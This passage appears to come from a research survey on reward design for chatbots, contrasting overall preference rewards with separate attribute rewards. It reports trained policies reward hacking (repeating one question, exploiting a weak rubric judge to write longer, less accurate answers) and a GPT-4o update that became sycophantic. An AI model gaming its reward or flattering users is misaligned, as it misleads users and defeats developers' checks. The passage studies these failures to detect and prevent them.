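In ordinary conversation, people react by laughing, sounding pleased or going quiet, rather than by giving scores. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tried to use such reactions as rewards. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They devised 30 possible rewards and kept eight that were higher for replies users had voted up. The eight included the user's laughter and positive sentiment, how closely the bot's words matched the user's, and whether the bot asked questions.

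Training used only these recorded conversations, so that users could not teach the bots bad behaviour in live chats. Without a KL penalty, the policy exploited the reward for questions by writing almost nothing but questions, including "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences. New users then talked to each bot and rated it on seven-point scales. The last column shows how positively users reacted, in standard deviations from the average.

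| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Trained with KL penalty, first version | 2.23 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Trained with KL penalty, second version | 1.98 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The training made users laugh more and sound happier, as intended, but they rated the conversations worse. Jaques and colleagues think the bots repeated themselves because they had settled on a narrow range of topics that drew good reactions in a small dataset. This explanation is plausible because reducing repetition was the most effective improvement in See and colleagues' study.

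None of the eight bots trained on a single reward beat the original bot's quality rating of 2.65. The bot trained on users' sentiment came closest, at 2.60, and the bot trained on votes got 2.53. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that users' reactions are a better signal than votes, which users seldom cast, but each rating has a margin of error of about 0.5.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, replaced the user with a prediction. They wrote 30 positive reactions, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones. A language model estimates how likely each would be as the user's next message, and the reply's reward is

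average log-probability of the positive reactions − average log-probability of the negative ones

The reward needs both positive and negative reactions. The full reward agreed with existing preference labels in 66.4% of cases, compared with 54.7% for positive reactions alone and 57.5% for negative reactions alone. One possible reason is that some replies make any comment more likely, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this effect.

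DPO on pairs chosen this way raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.7 to 33.2 without new human labels. Pairs chosen by ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million comparisons, raised it to 41.4. The reactions fall into three groups, for understanding, engagement and following instructions, so the reward is fine-grained in its attributes. But the reactions did not come from real users, which makes the method closer to a judge model than to Jaques and colleagues' experiment.

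Both methods use the way people respond to each other in conversation to measure the listener's approval. A policy that maximises laughter, for example, will learn to talk like a comedian rather than a friend, because a comedian's audience laughs more than a friend does.

### Who needs a model that sounds human?

HAL's weights reward making typos, losing patience and ending the chat, which few people want from an assistant. Its largest weight also discourages long responses, even though some questions need them.

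Song and colleagues also warn that human-like systems can mislead users or win too much trust, especially from people who are emotionally vulnerable or need medical, legal or financial advice. They recommend that any deployed system disclose that it is an AI. But their validity check throws out conversations in which the model mentions being an AI, whereas Sparrow had a rule against claiming to be human. A policy trained on AnthroDial's criteria therefore learns to avoid saying it is an AI, so the app around it would have to tell users.

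Simulated patients and practice partners are a different case because the user knows that the partner is a model, and imitation is the point. A medical student learning to break bad news gets little practice from a patient who is articulate, cheerful and comforted by the first kind sentence. Developers who train a tutoring model on simulated students have the same problem. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so the tutor could score well without teaching better.

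For these uses, the model has to resemble a particular kind of person as well as sound human. Neither HAL nor the persona study compared its trained patient simulators with records of real patients. Abdulhai and colleagues caution that a consistent character can still be a stereotype, and advise against using their models in therapy or teaching without validation and human oversight.

An assistant may still benefit from a few human habits, such as checking an ambiguous request or answering only what the user asked. Separate attributes are most useful here because a developer can reward brevity without rewarding typos, whereas a labeler who picks the reply that "sounds more human" rewards both. But the developer can't use the weights learned from data unchanged. HAL's weight for follow-up questions is negative, so anyone who wants an assistant to ask "What's it on?" would have to change the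 sign by hand.

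## Which rewards are easier to exploit?

A policy learns whatever raises its score, including replies that exploit mistakes in the reward, so choosing the right attributes doesn't guarantee that it will improve on them as the developer intended. With an overall reward, the policy can raise its score with anything that pleases raters, such as flattery. With separate attributes, it may satisfy each one literally while other qualities decline. For example, Wu and colleagues' policy copied out whole passages when it had no relevance reward.

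### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose people comparing replies to nervous speakers preferred the more sympathetic ones, but none of the replies had more than two sympathetic sentences. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to add 0.3 to the reward for every sympathetic sentence, even though people would find a third unnecessary and a fourth tiresome. The numbers below are invented.

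| Sympathetic sentences | Real quality | Reward | Reward minus weak KL penalty | Reward minus strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.56 | −0.08 |

Reward and quality rise together up to two sentences of sympathy, so the reward model would look accurate on data like its training set. Without a KL penalty, the policy keeps adding sympathy while quality falls. With the weak penalty, four sentences still score best. Doubling β makes two sentences score best, which is what people want, but the developer can't know which β is right without measuring quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) concludes from earlier experiments that the KL penalty alone does not prevent this kind of exploitation.

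The term "over-optimisation" comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality throughout training would take a great many human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train a second reward model, and the policy learned from that second model. The gold model's scores showed when the policy had stopped improving. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, over-optimisation is a recurring problem in real training runs, and a developer who watches only the reward won't notice it.

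### Thumbs-up and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correcting. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards it already combined. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new reward can have this effect even if the main reward is unchanged. Suppose the main reward gives 0.8 to a reply that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that flatters them, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main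 reward has a weight of 1, the correction has the higher total only when the thumbs reward's weight is below 0.4.

Before the release, automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It started withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left OpenAI, who thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

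A thumbs-up also records only how one reply felt at the time. OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Scoring whole sessions would not necessarily have helped, since people can enjoy being flattered throughout a session.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

Researchers already suspected that human preferences encourage sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 23 features of each pair of replies to predict which one people had chosen, and were right 71.3% of the time. When other qualities were equal, people were more likely to choose the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

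Later work suggests that this preference is fairly weak and often reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much replies in three datasets agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims by users | Correct factual claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
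|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is for agreeing with people who are right. The worrying exception is Arena, where voters strongly favoured replies that supported mistaken moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, came from five countries and slightly preferred the opposite. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive may therefore matter as much as whether to use overall preferences.

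Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. It gives each reply a probability proportional to

probability under the starting model × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the agreeing reply in only 52.5% of comparisons. But the ideal policy agrees 40% of the time with β at 0.1, and 65% with β at 0.05.

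To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a false belief and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Optimising the reward by choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

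*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present once the models had learned to imitate example answers. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for one model, came from training on problems with checkable answers, which involves no human preferences.

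This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect, because stronger models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote many of the example answers. All three tested models also learned from fixed pairs, using DPO or a similar method, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning for the GPT-4o update.

### Criteria that reward agreement

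Scoring attributes separately doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy, because a developer can define an attribute in a way that rewards it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness favoured replies that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

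For each value, the team trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on these criteria and another on criteria for the opposite value. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on neutral criteria. The gap is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result applies to badly defined criteria rather than to criteria in general. One advantage of written criteria is that a developer could have spotted the line about avoiding corrections before training began.

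### One question, over and over

A simple measure of an attribute is especially easy to exploit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained a small chatbot by having it talk to a copy of itself. It tested five rewards: for positive sentiment, asking questions, staying close in meaning to the other speaker's message, avoiding repetition and avoiding toxic language. A message could earn the question reward just by containing a question word and a question mark.

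The team compared two learning methods. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the probability of each word. Their own method, VHRL, also adjusted a representation of the whole message that the chatbot computed before generating the words. People then chatted with the bots and rated them on seven-point scales.

| Reward | Learning method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
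| None | None | 2.84 | 4.43 |
| Questions | REINFORCE | 2.39 | 2.45 |
| Questions | VHRL | 3.27 | 4.47 |
| All five | REINFORCE | 2.89 | 3.67 |
| All five | VHRL | 2.91 | 4.26 |

When trained with REINFORCE on the question reward, the policy soon repeated a single question. VHRL used the same reward but produced the highest-rated bot, so whether a policy exploits the reward this way depends partly on the learning method. Combining all five rewards made repetition less effective, because the policy now lost some reward by repeating a question. But quality was then barely higher than without reinforcement learning, and diversity was lower. Different people rated the bots trained on the question reward alone, so small differences between their scores and those of the other bots mean little.

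### Passing the rubric

Current rubrics are much more detailed, but policies exploit them too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a separate rubric for each question. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. Three stronger models not used in training checked the judge's decisions.

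When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors. For example, the judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Early in training, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the judge newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

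Better marking could not fix gaps in the rubrics. The checkers compared medical answers from the policy trained with the stronger judge with the original model's answers. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
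| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer includes than every way an answer could be wrong or bloated. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, more of which were false. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they did not train on a rebalanced rubric to confirm the cause.

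The checkers' overall verdicts showed a decline that the rubric scores did not, but this doesn't show that an overall verdict would be a safer reward. The policy had never trained on those verdicts, so it couldn't have learned to exploit them. When Reflection first trained Beam on a single verdict for each reply, the policy exploited that too. A fair test would train one policy on each kind of reward and have people rate both policies at regular intervals, which none of these studies did.

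The questions also called for single answers rather than conversation, and models judged all the answers. The closest evidence on dialogue comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with the weaker judge reached its best score on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

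### Are named attributes easier to monitor?

Supporters of fine-grained rewards argue that separate scores make exploitation easier to notice. If completeness rises while accuracy falls, a developer can see both changes, whereas a single score may just go up. The scores in the last table show this pattern, but they came from a separate evaluation, and the rubrics gave little weight to the qualities that declined. Similarly, HAL's simulated patients lost variety, which was not among HAL's traits. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but this did not help without a release test that measured it.

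A developer can also look for exploitation without separate scores. *InfoRM* (2024) describes an overall reward model with an indicator of over-optimisation, computed from the model's internal representation of each reply. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the checkers' scores. With the weaker judge, the training reward gave no sign that training should stop.

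Such warnings are hard to test when nobody knows exactly when exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge model so that they can see when a policy starts exploiting one. They then check whether an AI agent can find that moment in the training logs.

In some cases, developers have corrected a problem after detecting it. Reflection noticed Beam's needless questions and added a grader that made them less common. OpenAI withdrew its update and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, although it discovered the problem through early use rather than an attribute score. Mahmoud and colleagues diagnosed the problem but left changes to the rubrics for later work.

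### Limits on each reward

One remedy is to stop increasing a reward once it no longer helps. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2, which had to write the next message in everyday conversations between people. Two rewards encouraged human-like replies. One measured how closely the wording matched the person's actual message, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing.

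Training on either reward alone first raised a separate evaluation score and then lowered it. The team estimated where the score would be highest and set limits of 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. Limits that took both rewards into account worked better than limits found for each one separately. The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to its starting model while holding both rewards at their limits. It changed each reward's weight during training in proportion to

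limit − current score

The weight on the intent score rises when the score is 0.44 and falls when it reaches 0.52, where it can become negative and push the score back towards 0.48. This method beat PPO with fixed weights and remained stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

It is not clear that the conversations were better. Moskovitz and colleagues scored them by averaging six automatic measures of wording and variety, which they chose to show over-optimisation rather than to match human opinion. They also used this score to set the limits and to judge the results. A developer would need human ratings, or a good substitute, to know where the limits should be.

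### Stronger reward models and fresh labels

Larger reward models and more training data reduce over-optimisation, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). It also proposes combining several reward models so that one model's error matters less. The stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study reduced the drop in overall quality by more than half in both subjects, but the checkers still preferred the original model's answers because the rubrics had the same gaps.

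*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to adapt to one fixed list, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from an overall reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right amount produces the smallest change to the trained policy that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a detector for agreement. Because people often agree by implication or omission, any detector will make mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit those mistakes too.

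Developers can collect new human ratings instead of relying on a fixed model of what people want. Moskovitz and colleagues say that collecting ratings regularly during training, and stopping early when they decline, is a simple but expensive remedy. Reflection collected new labels for Beam every two weeks. But new labels don't help when people like the fault, and users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked the update. OpenAI has since promised to give more weight to expert testers' doubts, even when user ratings are good.
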